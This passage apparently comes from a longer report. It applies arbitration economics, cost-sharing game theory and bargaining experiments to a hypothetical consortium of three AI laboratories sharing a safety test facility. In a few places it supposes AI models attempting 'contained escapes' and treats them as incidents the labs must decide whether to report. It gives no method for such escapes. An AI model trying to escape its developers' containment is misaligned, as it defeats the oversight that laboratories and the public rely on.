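Hadfield and Bozovic call these contracts scaffolding because they support the relationship while the parties work out what it requires. One interviewee described a ban on using a partner's technology to improve one's own, and asked whether fixing a bug counted as an improvement. An AI safety consortium could face a similar question about whether a contained escape is serious. Lawyers disagree less than lay people about such questions because they share methods for resolving ambiguity. The law also requires a yes or no answer, while a trade association or a group of engineers can say that no established practice exists.

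The sample was small, the firms described their own conduct, and the researchers collected none of the contracts, so the interviews can't show how common the practice is. *Do Networks Govern Contracts?* also presents evidence that companies in highly innovative markets rely heavily on the formal legal system. It finds that they use formal contracts more as they become better connected, because the networks that spread news of bad behaviour also leak technical information. AI laboratories have reason to fear such leaks when they tell one another about the weaknesses of their models. A rival might gain more from misusing one report than from years of cooperation, in which case the threat to stop cooperating would not deter it.

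### When the parties settle before a ruling

An interpreter who can make binding rulings affects the members even before ruling, because each side compares every offer with the ruling it expects. In the cost dispute, for example, C has offered to pay 7.5 a year and A and B demand 9. Suppose they have agreed to arbitration, and C expects the arbitrator to set its payment at 7.9 while A and B expect 8.6. Both sides are somewhat optimistic, as people in a dispute often are.

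If a ruling costs each side 0.2 in fees and staff time, spread over the same years as the payments, C will offer at most 7.9 + 0.2 = 8.1. A and B will accept no less than 8.6 − 0.2 = 8.4. No figure suits both sides, so they go to the arbitrator. If a ruling costs each side 0.4, C will go up to 8.3 and A and B will go down to 8.2. Both sides then prefer any payment between 8.2 and 8.3 to a ruling. Economists call this settlement range the contract zone. It exists when the combined cost of a ruling exceeds the difference between the payments the two sides expect from it, here 0.7.

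When arbitration is cheap, members may use it more often. A consortium could raise the fee to encourage settlement, but a high fee would also discourage a member with a good case and little money.

Farber and Katz (1979) showed in *Interest Arbitration, Outcomes, and the Incentive to Bargain* that a settlement range can exist even if a ruling costs nothing. They studied unions and public employers, for whom several American states had replaced the strike with binding arbitration. The parties don't know what the arbitrator will decide and may be risk-averse, so they would accept a somewhat worse result if it were certain. If s is the standard deviation of the ruling a party expects, and r measures its dislike of risk, the party will give up ½rs² to avoid the uncertainty. If C would give up 0.2 for certainty, and A and B would give up the same amount, the effect is the same as adding 0.2 to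 each side's costs. The settlement range from 8.2 to 8.3 then exists even though a ruling costs each side only 0.2.

Uncertainty about a ruling probably encourages settlement less among AI laboratories than among public employees. A union's members depend on their wages, whereas a large laboratory has little reason to pay for certainty about a few hundred thousand dollars. Farber and Katz noted that economists often assume private firms are risk-neutral. In the facility dispute, the expense and delay of a ruling are therefore likely to encourage settlement more than uncertainty about the outcome. Uncertainty could matter more in the rule dispute, because a ruling on what counts as serious might expose C to years of reporting and much bad publicity.

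Experience with an arbitrator affects the settlement range in two opposite ways. Past rulings bring the parties' expectations closer together, which makes settlement easier. They also reduce uncertainty, which gives risk-averse parties less reason to settle. For parties that care little about risk, the first effect should be larger. If published rulings raised C's expectation to 8.2 and lowered A and B's to 8.3, a cost of 0.2 each would create a settlement range from 8.1 to 8.4.

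Farber and Katz worried more about the second effect. They warned against letting an arbitrator mediate first, because the parties would learn what the ruling was likely to be and stop bargaining in earnest. Their advice suits a one-off dispute about money better than a dispute about a rule. An arbitrator who leaves the parties unsure what "serious" means may encourage them to settle the current case, but does nothing to prevent them from misreading the rule in the next one.

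The ruling that the parties expect also determines the terms on which they settle. In the Farber and Katz model, if both sides expect a ruling 0.3 higher than before, the negotiated payment also rises by 0.3. Whoever writes the arbitrator's instructions can therefore change what members pay even if no case goes to arbitration. Comparing settlements with rulings would not reveal this influence, because both move together.

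The more risk-averse side usually does worse in a settlement. Suppose everyone expects a ruling of 8.25, C would pay an extra 0.2 to avoid the risk, and A and B would give up only 0.05. Both sides would accept any settlement from 8.2 to 8.45. If they settle at the midpoint, C pays 8.325, a little more than it would pay on average under arbitration.

### The chilling effect and final-offer arbitration

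The parties may also bargain differently because they expect the arbitrator to look at their positions. In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can choose any figure. Suppose the arbitrator takes the midpoint between the parties' last offers. With C at 7.5 and A and B at 9, C would have to pay 8.25. If C had raised its offer to 8 while A and B stayed at 9, the ruling would have been 8.5, so the concession would have cost C 0.25 a year. C would have done better with a more extreme offer, since offering 7 would have led to a ruling of 8.

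The chilling effect occurs when parties concede less in negotiation because they expect an arbitrator to split the difference. The economist David Bloom described it as the most serious objection to conventional arbitration. If a consortium adopts arbitration, its members could stop settling disputes by themselves.

The argument depends on whether arbitrators split the difference, which is hard to tell from their rulings. If both sides expect a ruling of about 8.25 on the merits, and one asks for 0.75 more and the other for 0.75 less, the ruling will fall in the middle even if the arbitrator ignores both positions. The chilling effect is also weaker if the arbitrator relies mainly on the facts. If the facts support a ruling of 8.1 and the arbitrator gives them four-fifths of the weight, C gains only 0.1 by moving its offer from 7.5 to 6.5, compared with 0.5 if the arbitrator split the difference.

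Arbitrators may still have a good reason to consider the offers. In *Learning in Equilibrium Models of Arbitration* (1988), the arbitrator learns from them. A, B and C know far more than any outsider about how they use the facility, and a modest offer may signal a strong case. But as long as the arbitrator relies on offers in this way, the parties have some incentive to choose offers that will sway the ruling.

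Final-offer arbitration, which the economist Carl Stevens argued for in 1966, is meant to remove the incentive to hold out. Each side submits one figure, and the arbitrator must pick one of the two without changing it. An extreme offer is risky because the arbitrator will probably pick the other one, so each side has to weigh its chance of winning against how much it would gain by winning.

Suppose the arbitrator has their own view of the fair payment and picks the offer closer to it. Vincent Crawford, another economist, examined what happens when both sides know that view exactly. If it is 8.1, a side that makes an offer more favorable to itself can lose to an offer slightly closer to 8.1, so both sides offer 8.1. Conventional arbitration would also give 8.1, so the choice of method makes no difference. The parties might well settle at 8.1 without a hearing, but that would save them only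 the arbitrator's fee.

Farber showed in separate work on final offers that uncertainty changes the result. Suppose both sides think the arbitrator's view is equally likely to lie anywhere between 7.5 and 9. If C offers 7.5 and A and B demand 9, each side has an even chance of winning, and C pays 8.25 on average. If C raises its offer to 8, it wins two times in three, but its average payment rises to 8.33. A and B also gain nothing by lowering their demand. If neither side minds the risk, both keep their original positions of 7.5 and 9.

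The offers move closer together when the parties are less uncertain. If both sides knew that the arbitrator's view lay between 8 and 8.5, those would be the two offers. Dislike of risk also changes the offers. If C dislikes risk, it might well prefer to offer 8, winning more often but paying more on average. Kong, Silveira and Tang found this pattern in New Jersey public-sector wage disputes, where risk aversion made a party more likely to win but weakened its overall position. Counting each side's wins therefore would not show a consortium whether its arbitrators were fair.

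Final-offer arbitration was supposed to encourage settlement by making the outcome more uncertain. Farber and Katz doubted that it always does so, because each side can influence the chance that the arbitrator picks its offer by changing that offer. Greater uncertainty also widens the range of settlements both sides would accept only if the parties' dislike of risk outweighs any taste for it. Laboratory experiments have tested these predictions with people bargaining for real money.

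The method also prevents the arbitrator from choosing a better figure than either side offers. In their model of the New Jersey disputes, Kong and colleagues found that the arbitrator learns less of what the parties know under conventional arbitration, but that it still performs better overall because the arbitrator is free to choose the award. That freedom may matter even more in a rule dispute, where the arbitrator's choice also applies to later cases. If A wants a full report on every contained escape and C wants none, the sensible answer might be a short note, but the arbitrator could choose that only if one side had proposed it.

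### Three sides, private information and disobedience

The settlement calculation treats A and B as one party with one expectation, but each has to agree to a settlement. Suppose that each benefits from half of every dollar C pays, and that their shared expectation of 8.6 is the average of A's 8.4 and B's 8.8. When a ruling costs their side 0.4, A will accept 8.0 but B will insist on 8.4. C still goes no higher than 8.3, so no payment in the earlier range of 8.2 to 8.3 is acceptable to all three. At a payment of 8.3, A is 0.15 better off than it expects to be after a ruling and B is 0.05 worse off, so A could rescue the settlement by compensating B and still gain. With more members, somebody has to find and arrange more of these side payments.

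Another assumption is that the parties find a settlement whenever one exists. Farber and Katz state it explicitly and set aside problems of communication. In practice, C will not reveal that it would pay 8.3, because A and B would then ask for exactly that. C might claim that its limit is 8.1, and A and B might believe it and go to the arbitrator. A range as narrow as 0.1 is easy to miss. A mediator could tell them that a settlement is possible if both sides had told it their true limits.

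The members of a consortium also don't know how much the others value the relationship. In the Californian interviews, executives tried to infer this from whether a partner kept to the contract. A laboratory that submits a report late because its lawyers were slow may therefore appear to be preparing to leave. If the others begin to prepare for its departure, their preparations give it a reason to leave.

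Farber and Katz also assume that the parties are dividing a fixed amount, so their model understates the room for settlement in a consortium whose members can trade other things. Suppose A and B could give C extra hours at the facility that are worth 0.6 a year to C and cost them 0.2. Even if a ruling costs each side only 0.2, C would pay up to 8.7 for a settlement that includes the hours, and A and B would accept as little as 8.6. An arbitrator who may decide only the payment could not order this trade.

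Finally, the calculation assumes that the members obey the ruling. A court can make C pay what it owes under an arbitral award, but it can't make C's engineers write candid reports about later incidents. They will do that only if C still wants to belong to the consortium. In the earlier example, the future of the relationship is worth 12.8 to C when p is 0.1 and 17.7 when p is 0.05. C would therefore refuse an order that cost it 15 to carry out if p were 0.1, but would obey it if an interpreter had made misreadings rare enough to lower p to 0.05.

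C's outside option limits a ruling on yearly payments in a similar way. Suppose membership in the consortium is worth 3 a year to C when it pays 7.5, and C could get 2 a year by testing its models with a university instead. C will then pay at most 8.5, unless the agreement makes leaving expensive. A ruling of 8.6, which A and B expect, would make C leave once it was free to do so.

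## Theory of dividing shared costs

C's offer of $7.5 million and the $9 million that A and B demand both follow from accepted ways of dividing a bill. Both are calculated from what a facility would cost each laboratory, and each pair of laboratories, without the others. Alone, A and B would each pay $6 million a year for a facility of the size they need, and C, which tests larger models, would pay $12 million. A and B together would pay $8 million, either of them with C would pay $14 million, and all three pay $15 million. Three separate facilities would cost $24 million, so cooperation saves $9 million a year, and the members disagree about how to divide that saving.

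### Three divisions of the same bill

Under an equal split, each member pays 5. The split is easy to calculate, and nobody needs to know what the alternatives would have cost. But C saves 7 a year, while A and B save only 1 each.

C's offer divides the bill in proportion to stand-alone cost. The bill of 15 is 62.5 per cent of the total stand-alone cost of 24, so each member pays 62.5 per cent of what it would have paid alone, or 3.75 for A, 3.75 for B and 7.5 for C.

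A and B rely on the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Imagine that the members join one at a time and each pays whatever its arrival adds to the bill. Whoever joins first pays the most, so the method averages each member's added cost over all the orders in which they could join. Three members can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
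|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 9 |

*Game Representations and Extensions of the Shapley Value* (2024) offers a more intuitive justification for averaging over imaginary queues. Members pay the same shares as they would if the cost of each component of the project were split equally among the members who use it. The costs in this example fit a facility where everybody uses equipment costing 3, each of the three pairs of members shares equipment costing 1, and A, B and C each have equipment that only they use, costing 1, 1 and 7. C then pays 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 7, which is again 9.

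A and B can also point out that C contributes no more to the savings than they do. Any two of the three save 4 by joining, and under the Shapley value each member saves 3. C can answer that its budget is twice as large as A's or B's and that it should get the same percentage discount. If C pays 9, it gets a quarter off its stand-alone cost, while A and B get half off theirs. Both positions are reasonable, and no further fact about the facility would show which is right.

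One could try to choose by agreeing on general principles first. According to *Industrial Symbiotic Relations as Cooperative Games* (2018), the Shapley value is the only formula that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the bill.
- Members with the same effect on costs pay the same.
- A member whose presence saves nothing pays its stand-alone cost.
- If the members share two projects, their shares of the separate bills add up to their shares of the combined bill.

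C's formula breaks the third condition. Suppose a fourth laboratory, D, has needs so different that including it saves nothing, so it adds its full stand-alone cost of 8 to the bill. Under proportional division, D would pay 5.75 and the others would cover the remaining 2.25. Nobody would admit D, but a member that saved the group very little would get about the same subsidy.

There are many other formulas. *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems* (Tijs and Driessen, 1986) surveys several and adds a new one. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1982) compares seven methods on a real water system and concludes that no single method is best.

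### The core

A division can also fail because some members would do better without the rest. The core is the set of divisions that cover the bill without any member or subgroup paying more than it would on its own. In the example, A and B may each pay at most 6, and C at most 12. A and B together may pay at most 8, and C and either one of them at most 14.

The equal split fails this test because A and B together pay 10 but could have their own facility for 8. Including C adds 7 to the bill, raising it from 8 to 15, but C pays only 5, so A and B subsidise C by 2.

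The other two divisions are in the core. A and B together pay 7.5 under C's formula and 6 under their own, and every other subgroup also pays less than its limit. If A and B pay equal amounts, C could pay anything from 7 to 12 without giving anyone a reason to split off. The core therefore excludes the equal split but does not determine whether C should pay 7.5 or 9.

*Cost allocations in interval inventory situations* (2025) notes that the Shapley value always lies in the core when costs are concave, meaning that a newcomer adds less to the bill the more members have already joined. C, for example, adds 12 if it joins first, 8 if it joins second and 7 if it joins third. A consortium's costs may not be concave, because a late arrival could be expensive if it brings membership to the size at which a second site or an extra layer of security is needed.

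Two ways of dividing the cost of a Swedish water system failed this test in a study by Young and colleagues. They sorted 18 municipalities into six groups, because they would otherwise have had to cost 262,143 possible combinations. The Shapley value assigned three neighbouring groups together 430,000 kronor more than the 27.26 million that a system of their own would have cost. Division by population did much worse, since the group around Malmö had to pay 34.2 million when it could have supplied itself for 20.8 million.

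Yet the municipalities' association did divide its costs by population. Young and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the more refined formulas require estimates of demand and of alternatives that may be unreliable or may not exist. AI laboratories would have the same difficulty, since few could confidently estimate what a test facility of their own would cost in five years.

### Who pays for an overrun

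Suppose the members have accepted the division 3, 3, 9, and the bill then rises from 15 to 21. Their agreement states what each owes when the bill is 15, but not who pays the extra 6. At least three rules are plausible:

| Rule for the extra 6 | A | B | C | New totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5, 5, 11 |
| In proportion to Shapley shares | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.2, 4.2, 12.6 |
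| Whoever caused it, here C | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3, 3, 15 |

If the alternatives still cost what they did before, running A and B's Shapley calculation again with the new total of 21 splits the overrun equally. Only the last member to join adds more than before, and it adds 6 more. Each member is last in two of the six orders, so each pays 2 more. The members still have to choose a rule, since the equal split is one of the three already under consideration. It is the cheapest of them for C, whose own formula, applied to 21, would charge it 3 of the extra 6. A laboratory may therefore want a different formula for an overrun than the one it argued for when it signed.

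Young and colleagues asked why members with very different stakes should share unforeseen costs equally. They preferred to divide an overrun in proportion to what each member saves by taking part. The two methods give A, B and C the same shares of the overrun if they start from 3, 3 and 9, because each saves 3. If they start from C's formula, C saves twice as much as A or B and would pay 3 of the overrun.

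Some formulas can lower a member's payment when the total cost rises. In the Swedish case, the researchers raised the total bill by 4 million kronor and recalculated everyone's share. Under the nucleolus, a formula that makes the gain of the least satisfied subgroup as large as possible, one group's payment fell from 5.0 to 4.5 million kronor. The method then used for American reservoirs also lowered that group's payment. A member that pays less after an overrun has little reason to help prevent one, so a consortium should check any formula for this defect before adopting it.

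Charging whoever caused the overrun gives members the best reason to control costs, but someone has to establish the cause. For example, member C may have asked for a larger computing cluster, while member A delivered its specifications late and the price of chips rose. An expert could work out how much each change added to the bill. But whether C should also pay for the price rise that hit its late order depends on what the members meant by "caused", so that is a dispute over the rule.

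An overrun can also remove every stable division. The limits for the three pairs are 8, 14 and 14. They add up to 36 and count each member twice, so no division can satisfy all three once the bill exceeds 18. At a bill of 21, the members would have done better with two facilities, one for A and B and one for C, for a total of 20. By then, though, they may have spent the money and given up the alternatives. A member that can still leave cheaply then has a strong position. If the others charged C the whole overrun, it would pay 15 for something it could build for 12.

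### Free riding

The members also have to decide how much safety work to pay for, and some of this work benefits them whether they pay or not. A set of tests for dangerous capabilities, for example, costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose one set costs 1 and is worth 1.2 to C and 0.5 each to A and B. C would buy it even at the full price, so A and B can wait and pay nothing. A second set also costs 1, but is worth only 0.8 to C and 0.3 each to A and B. None of them would buy it alone, even though it is worth 1.4 to them together.

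Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, predicted that members of international organisations would together provide too little, because each pays the full cost of what it provides but gets only part of the benefit. They also predicted that the members that value the work most would bear more than their share of the cost. Among 14 NATO countries in 1964, those with larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of their income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (a value of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical).

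Their remedy is for members to agree in advance what percentage of any additional cost each will pay. If C pays 60 per cent of the second set of tests and A and B pay 20 per cent each, as in the Shapley division, all three gain from buying it. With equal thirds, A and B would each pay 0.33 for something worth 0.3 to them, and would vote against it. The percentages therefore have to reflect, at least roughly, how much each member benefits.

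NATO paid for shared depots and pipelines through negotiated percentages of this kind. The pattern was reversed there, with larger economies tending to spend a smaller percentage of their income (a correlation of −0.54). This is limited support for the remedy, because many smaller members had their own reasons to pay. The facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries.

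Olson and Zeckhauser also concluded from such private benefits that some rivalry among allies can increase what they contribute. An AI consortium could use this rivalry by giving members that pay more the first choice of testing hours. It can also bar laboratories that do not pay from its facility, but it can't stop them from benefiting when better testing prevents an accident that would have damaged the whole industry.

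### Why members misstate what they gain

If payments follow benefits, every member has a reason to understate its benefit. Formulas based on stand-alone costs have a similar weakness, since C knows far better than A and B what its own facility would cost. If C persuaded them that its facility would cost 10 instead of 12, and the other estimates stayed the same, C would save about 0.7 a year under either its own formula or theirs.

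Economists have looked for schemes in which members do best by reporting their valuations honestly. Suppose access to the facility is worth 3.5 to A, 2.8 to B and 10.5 to C. The total of 16.8 exceeds the cost of 15, so the members should build it. In one scheme, each member reports its valuation, but the price it pays depends only on the other members' reports. A pays the part of the cost that B's and C's valuations do not cover, which is 15 − 2.8 − 10.5 = 1.7. Similarly, B pays 1.0 and C pays 8.7. A's report affects whether the members build the facility but not what A pays for it, so A has no reason to lie.

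These payments add up to only 11.4, which leaves 3.6 of the bill unpaid. If the members split that shortfall equally, A owes another 1.2. Covering the bill this way gives A a reason to lie. If A claims that access is worth only 1.8 to it, its price stays at 1.7, but the shortfall drops to 0.2 and A's share of it is less than 0.1.

Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, identified the only family of schemes that chooses efficiently and makes truthful reporting each member's best strategy, whatever the others report. In 1979 they proved that in a general setting such schemes cannot also balance the budget, that is, always collect exactly what is needed. A consortium that wants a general guarantee therefore has to give up truthful reports, efficient choices or a balanced budget.

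Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, recommended giving up efficiency when members share the cost of access to a service. In a scheme they studied, each member can accept or refuse its Shapley share, and the shares are recalculated whenever someone refuses. If B's share is 3 but access is worth only 2.8 to it, B refuses. The shares for A and C then rise to 4 and 10, so A refuses too. C would then have to pay 12 alone, so it also refuses. None of them could have gained by lying, but together they lose a facility worth 1.8 more than it costs.

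When costs are concave, as they are here, the Shapley formula has the smallest worst-case loss in the class of schemes that Moulin and Shenker considered. A and B can therefore argue for their formula without relying on any idea of fairness. But this argument is of limited use in their dispute, because all three members already want the facility.

Giving up efficiency also creates a political problem. In *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, Nath and Sandholm (2016) proved that a scheme with truthful reports and a balanced budget must ignore at least one member's valuation when it chooses among the options. The proof covers schemes that don't use chance and don't favour any option in advance. The paper's examples include firms sharing a supercomputer. Ignoring one member does little harm per head in a large group, but in a group of three it means ignoring a third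 of the members, and equals would be unlikely to agree on which one.

Giving up the balanced budget requires an outside funder, such as a government or a foundation, to pay the missing 3.6. A weaker form of honesty requires only that telling the truth be best on average when the others also tell the truth. Nath and Sandholm note that this can be combined with efficiency and a balanced budget, but only if the members already share accurate beliefs about what the others' valuations are likely to be. Even then, according to *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016), such a scheme may leave some members worse off than if they had stayed out. The scheme is poorly suited to rival laboratories that keep their plans secret from one another.

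Despite the theorem, A, B and C may still tell the truth and reach a sensible bargain. Laboratories that have worked together for years may have a fair idea of what the facility is worth to each of them. But the result does suggest basing payments on what the consortium can measure. Young and colleagues observed that rough measures of benefit may be more persuasive than better ones because they are less open to dispute. Hours of use are an obvious measure for a test facility, but charging for every hour would give laboratories a reason to test less. Charging for capacity that each member reserves a year ahead would weaken that incentive.

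### Costs that are hard to price

Much of what members contribute to AI safety work has no agreed price, unlike the costs considered so far. Suppose C lets the facility use machines that would otherwise stand idle at night. The electricity costs C 0.4 a year, but renting the same computing would cost the consortium 1.5. C's cash payment differs by 1.1 depending on which figure the members credit, which is most of the 1.5 in dispute. If C could have used the machines to train a new model, it might claim an even larger credit.

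Staff time is also hard to value. A laboratory that lends an experienced security engineer loses more than the engineer's salary if it can't find a replacement. It may also gain, because the engineer comes back knowing how rivals test their models. Members could agree on a fixed credit for each day of an engineer's time. The credit would be slightly too high or too low in nearly every case, but members wouldn't have to argue about each person.

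They must also decide which costs belong to the shared work. The Swedish municipalities needed local pipes however they obtained their water, and the researchers found no clear boundary between these costs and those of the joint system. Suppose each laboratory employs an internal testing team that costs 4 a year, which it would need with or without the facility. Including these teams raises the shared bill to 27 and the stand-alone costs to 10, 10 and 16. Under proportional division, C then pays 12. Subtracting the cost of its own team leaves 8, compared with 7.5 when the teams were excluded. Under the Shapley value, C still pays 9 after the same subtraction. A consortium whose members are likely to argue about which costs are shared therefore has a practical reason to prefer the Shapley value.

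The hardest cost to estimate is the risk a member takes by reporting an incident. Suppose a report on C's failed escape would cost 0.2 to prepare, and C sees a 2 per cent chance that a leak would lose it 50 in lawsuits and customers. The expected cost is 1.2. If A and B would each gain 0.7 from reading the report, their combined gain of 1.4 exceeds that cost, so the group benefits. But C bears the whole cost and has no immediate reason to write the report.

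A and B could pay C 1.3 for the report, but they cannot check the 2 per cent or the 50, and C would have an incentive to exaggerate both. A standard payment per report would avoid disputes over these figures, but it might encourage trivial reports, and paying a laboratory each time its model misbehaves would look strange.

The members could instead agree to share certain losses after they occur. An accountant can verify a legal bill, which makes it a much better basis for payment than a forecast. If each laboratory paid the first part of its own losses, it would still have a reason to be careful. Damage to reputation would remain hard to cover, since C's customers might have left for another reason, such as a cheaper model. Reducing that risk is probably easier than compensating for it. For example, C's name could be removed from the report before A and B read it, although in a group of three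 they may guess.

### Whether to fix a formula early

If the members choose a formula before they know their positions, they have much less to argue about. Suppose A, B and C sign before any of them knows which will need the large facility, and each has a one-in-three chance. Each expects to pay (3 + 3 + 9)/3 = 5 under the Shapley value, and also 5 under proportional division. No formula favours any of them on average, so they can choose the one that is simplest or has the smallest spread of payments. Once C knows it is the large member, the choice between the two formulas changes its payment by 1.5 a year.

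The larger member has a further reason to settle the shares before it joins. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that alliance treaties usually don't set the shares, which puts the larger countries at a disadvantage. A large country can threaten to stay out before it signs, but once it has promised to help, the others doubt that it would withhold its contribution, since it values the alliance highly. If C has already announced its membership and moved its tests to the joint facility, it may struggle to convince A and B that it would leave over 1.5 a year.

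However, laboratories generally know which of them is large when they start negotiating, so C would recognise that the Shapley value costs it more. Members should find it easier to agree early on matters that are still uncertain for everyone, such as who will cause an overrun or whose model will next attempt an escape. Those rules are worth writing first, even if the members still have to bargain over the basic shares.

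An early formula can also become outdated. After the Swedish municipalities had planned their project, costs rose sharply, demand grew more slowly than expected, and local water was more plentiful than expected. These changes raised doubts about dividing the costs by population. Computing costs could change even faster. If cheaper chips cut the cost of a separate facility for C from 12 to 8, a fixed payment of 9 would give C a reason to leave.

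The members could guard against this by fixing the method and updating the figures at set intervals, perhaps every two years, with an outside accountant estimating the stand-alone costs. They would still argue about the estimates, such as whether C's own facility would cost 8 or 9, but an accountant can gather evidence on that, and the members would not have to reopen the choice of formula each time.

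## Laboratory experiments on bargaining and arbitration

C wants to pay 7.5, A and B want 9, and all three might wonder whether the prospect of arbitration would make a settlement more likely. Records of real disputes are a poor guide, because parties tend to take their hardest cases to arbitration. In a laboratory, researchers can give the same dispute to many pairs of people, change only the procedure and count how many pairs fail to agree. Because the subjects are mostly students bargaining over a few dollars, the experiments are better evidence of how a procedure affects incentives and judgement than of how often companies would go to arbitration.

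### When disagreement becomes cheaper

Much of the later work builds on *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems* (Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues, 1990). Pairs of subjects bargained over a sum of money. In one treatment, a pair that failed to agree lost the whole sum. In others, a computer settled the dispute by drawing an award from a fixed distribution, and the subjects knew that their offers could not influence it. Kritikos (2005), who compared these results with his own in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, reports that 11.2 per cent of the negotiations failed without arbitration and 33.8 per cent failed under conventional arbitration.

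Ashenfelter and colleagues took the extra disputes as confirmation of the chilling effect, in which bargainers hold back concessions because they expect the arbitrator to split the difference. But that can't explain these disputes, because an arbitrator that ignores the offers gives nobody a reason to hold back. A simpler explanation is that people disagree more often when disagreement costs them less.

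Arbitration can leave the parties better off even if it leads to more disputes. If A, B and C behaved like these subjects and had no arbitrator, they would have an 11.2 per cent chance of losing the facility's yearly saving of 9, an average loss of 1.0. With an arbitrator, they would have a 33.8 per cent chance of a ruling that costs the two sides 0.8 in total, an average loss of 0.27. The comparison is less favourable to arbitration if last year's cost shares carry over when talks fail, because the members then lose much less by disagreeing.

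The same experiment supported Farber and Katz's idea that uncertainty encourages settlement. Pairs facing conventional arbitration had fewer disputes when the computer's awards varied more, which suggests that at least some subjects disliked risk. This is a little surprising because the sums were small. It may mean that the people who negotiate for a large laboratory are more cautious than its finances require.

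Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, repeated the basic comparison with 48 pairs, mostly first- and second-year students at Utah State University. Each pair had 20 two-minute rounds to divide $2 by exchanging numbers on a screen, five under each of four procedures. Pairs again disagreed more often when a computer would decide the split than when disagreement meant losing the money.

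### Arbitrators who can see the offers

Kritikos used human arbitrators to test whether people hold back concessions to influence an arbitrator. He recruited 300 undergraduates as bargainers and 20 graduate students as arbitrators at a German university. Each pair of bargainers divided 259 units, worth 13.25 euros, by passing a sheet of offers back and forth. From the third offer on, every offer reduced the sum by 10 units. Fifty pairs got nothing if either side broke off the talks. Another fifty could call a conventional arbitrator, and the last fifty could call a final-offer arbitrator, each at a cost of 10 units. The arbitrators saw the sheet of offers but did not know who had written them.

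Four of the 50 pairs without arbitration (8 per cent) failed to agree, compared with 17 under conventional arbitration (34 per cent) and 7 under final-offer arbitration (14 per cent). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two kinds of arbitration, but it could well explain the difference between final-offer arbitration and no arbitration.

The bargainers also asked for more when the arbitrator could choose any figure. The median opening demand was 190 of the 259 units under conventional arbitration, 170 under final-offer arbitration and 165 without an arbitrator. In 12 of the 17 disputes under conventional arbitration, one side opened with a demand above the median and the other with a lower one. The arbitrators gave the more demanding side more than half in 11 of these cases, with an average award of 151 units, or 58 per cent. That side also usually called the arbitrator.

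Under final-offer arbitration, the arbitrators chose the offer closer to an equal split in all seven disputes. The bargainers seem to have expected this, because 80 per cent of the pairs split the money equally, compared with fewer than half of the pairs without an arbitrator.

This is good evidence that the chilling effect exists, but the design probably exaggerated it, because the arbitrators had only the size of the sum and the two sides' offers on which to base an award. An arbitrator in the facility dispute would also have cost estimates and records of use. Chilling is a greater danger in disputes with few records, such as one over how much of an overrun C caused when nobody documented the changes it requested.

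### Why the results on final offers conflict

Most other experiments have found more disputes under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration. Dorobiala, Pecorino and Van Boening (2024), in *An Experimental Comparison of Conventional and Final Offer Arbitration*, review several of them, including one by Cary Deck and colleagues, and add their own. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the dispute rate was under final-offer arbitration.

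| Experiment | Final-offer compared with conventional arbitration |
|---|---|
| Ashenfelter and colleagues | 10 points higher |
| Dickinson, two experiments | 5 to 7 points higher |
| Deck and colleagues | 12 points higher |
| Kritikos | 20 points lower |
| Dorobiala and colleagues, final offers after the talks | 15 points higher |
| Dorobiala and colleagues, final offers before the talks | 4 points lower |

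A difference in the instructions may account for part of the first result. Ashenfelter and colleagues showed subjects under conventional arbitration a list of 100 past awards, but showed those under final-offer arbitration pairs of past offers and which offer the computer had picked from each pair. Dickinson pointed out that this may have made the computer seem more predictable under final-offer arbitration, which would have given cautious bargainers less reason to settle. In his own experiment, he gave everyone the same kind of list. Final-offer arbitration still produced more disputes, although the difference was statistically significant in only one of his three comparisons.

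He suspected that optimism was the cause. In related experiments with 30 pairs, he asked subjects what settlement the computer would consider fair. On a scale where 500 was an equal split, the two sides expected 466 and 524 on average, each in its own favour. If both had been right, they would have received a combined $2.29 from a sum of $2. They were this optimistic even though they had seen a list of past decisions.

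Optimism explains why people go to arbitration, but it is less clear why it would lead them to prefer final-offer arbitration. Suppose the arbitrator's view of C's fair payment follows a bell curve centred on 8.25 with a standard deviation of 0.6. Offers of 7.5 and 9 are then 2.5 standard deviations apart, which is about the average distance in these experiments. If C wrongly believes the curve is centred on 7.95, it expects to pay 7.95 under conventional arbitration and 7.96 under final-offer arbitration, so the two methods look almost equally attractive. C would find final-offer arbitration more attractive only if the offers were further apart, or if people were more overconfident about which offer will win than about the figure an arbitrator will choose.

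A more convincing explanation for the contrast with Kritikos is that his arbitrators shared an obvious standard, the equal split, which the bargainers could predict. That is close to the case Crawford analysed, in which both sides know the arbitrator's view and offer exactly that. The computers drew their awards at random, so the bargainers remained uncertain and had reason to keep their offers apart. If so, final-offer arbitration would suit a consortium that has already agreed on a cost formula and disputes only a figure within it, but it would be a poor way to settle the first dispute over the word "serious", because nobody yet knows what standard the arbitrator will apply.

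Timing also matters. In the experiment by Dorobiala and colleagues, one player owed the other money, and an arbitrator would set the amount if they did not settle. The recipient knew whether the arbitrator's figure would lie between 50 and 300 cents or between 250 and 500. The payer knew only that the lower range was twice as likely. A ruling cost each player 75 cents, and the payer could make one settlement offer.

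Even a rational payer should sometimes end up in arbitration here. A player with a weak case expects an award of 175, or 100 after costs, and so will accept 100. A player with a strong case expects 375, or 300 after costs. Offering 300 would settle every case, but offering 100 costs the payer less on average, a total of 217, even though a third of cases then go to a ruling. A and B could face the same problem with C, which knows more than they do about how heavily it will use the facility.

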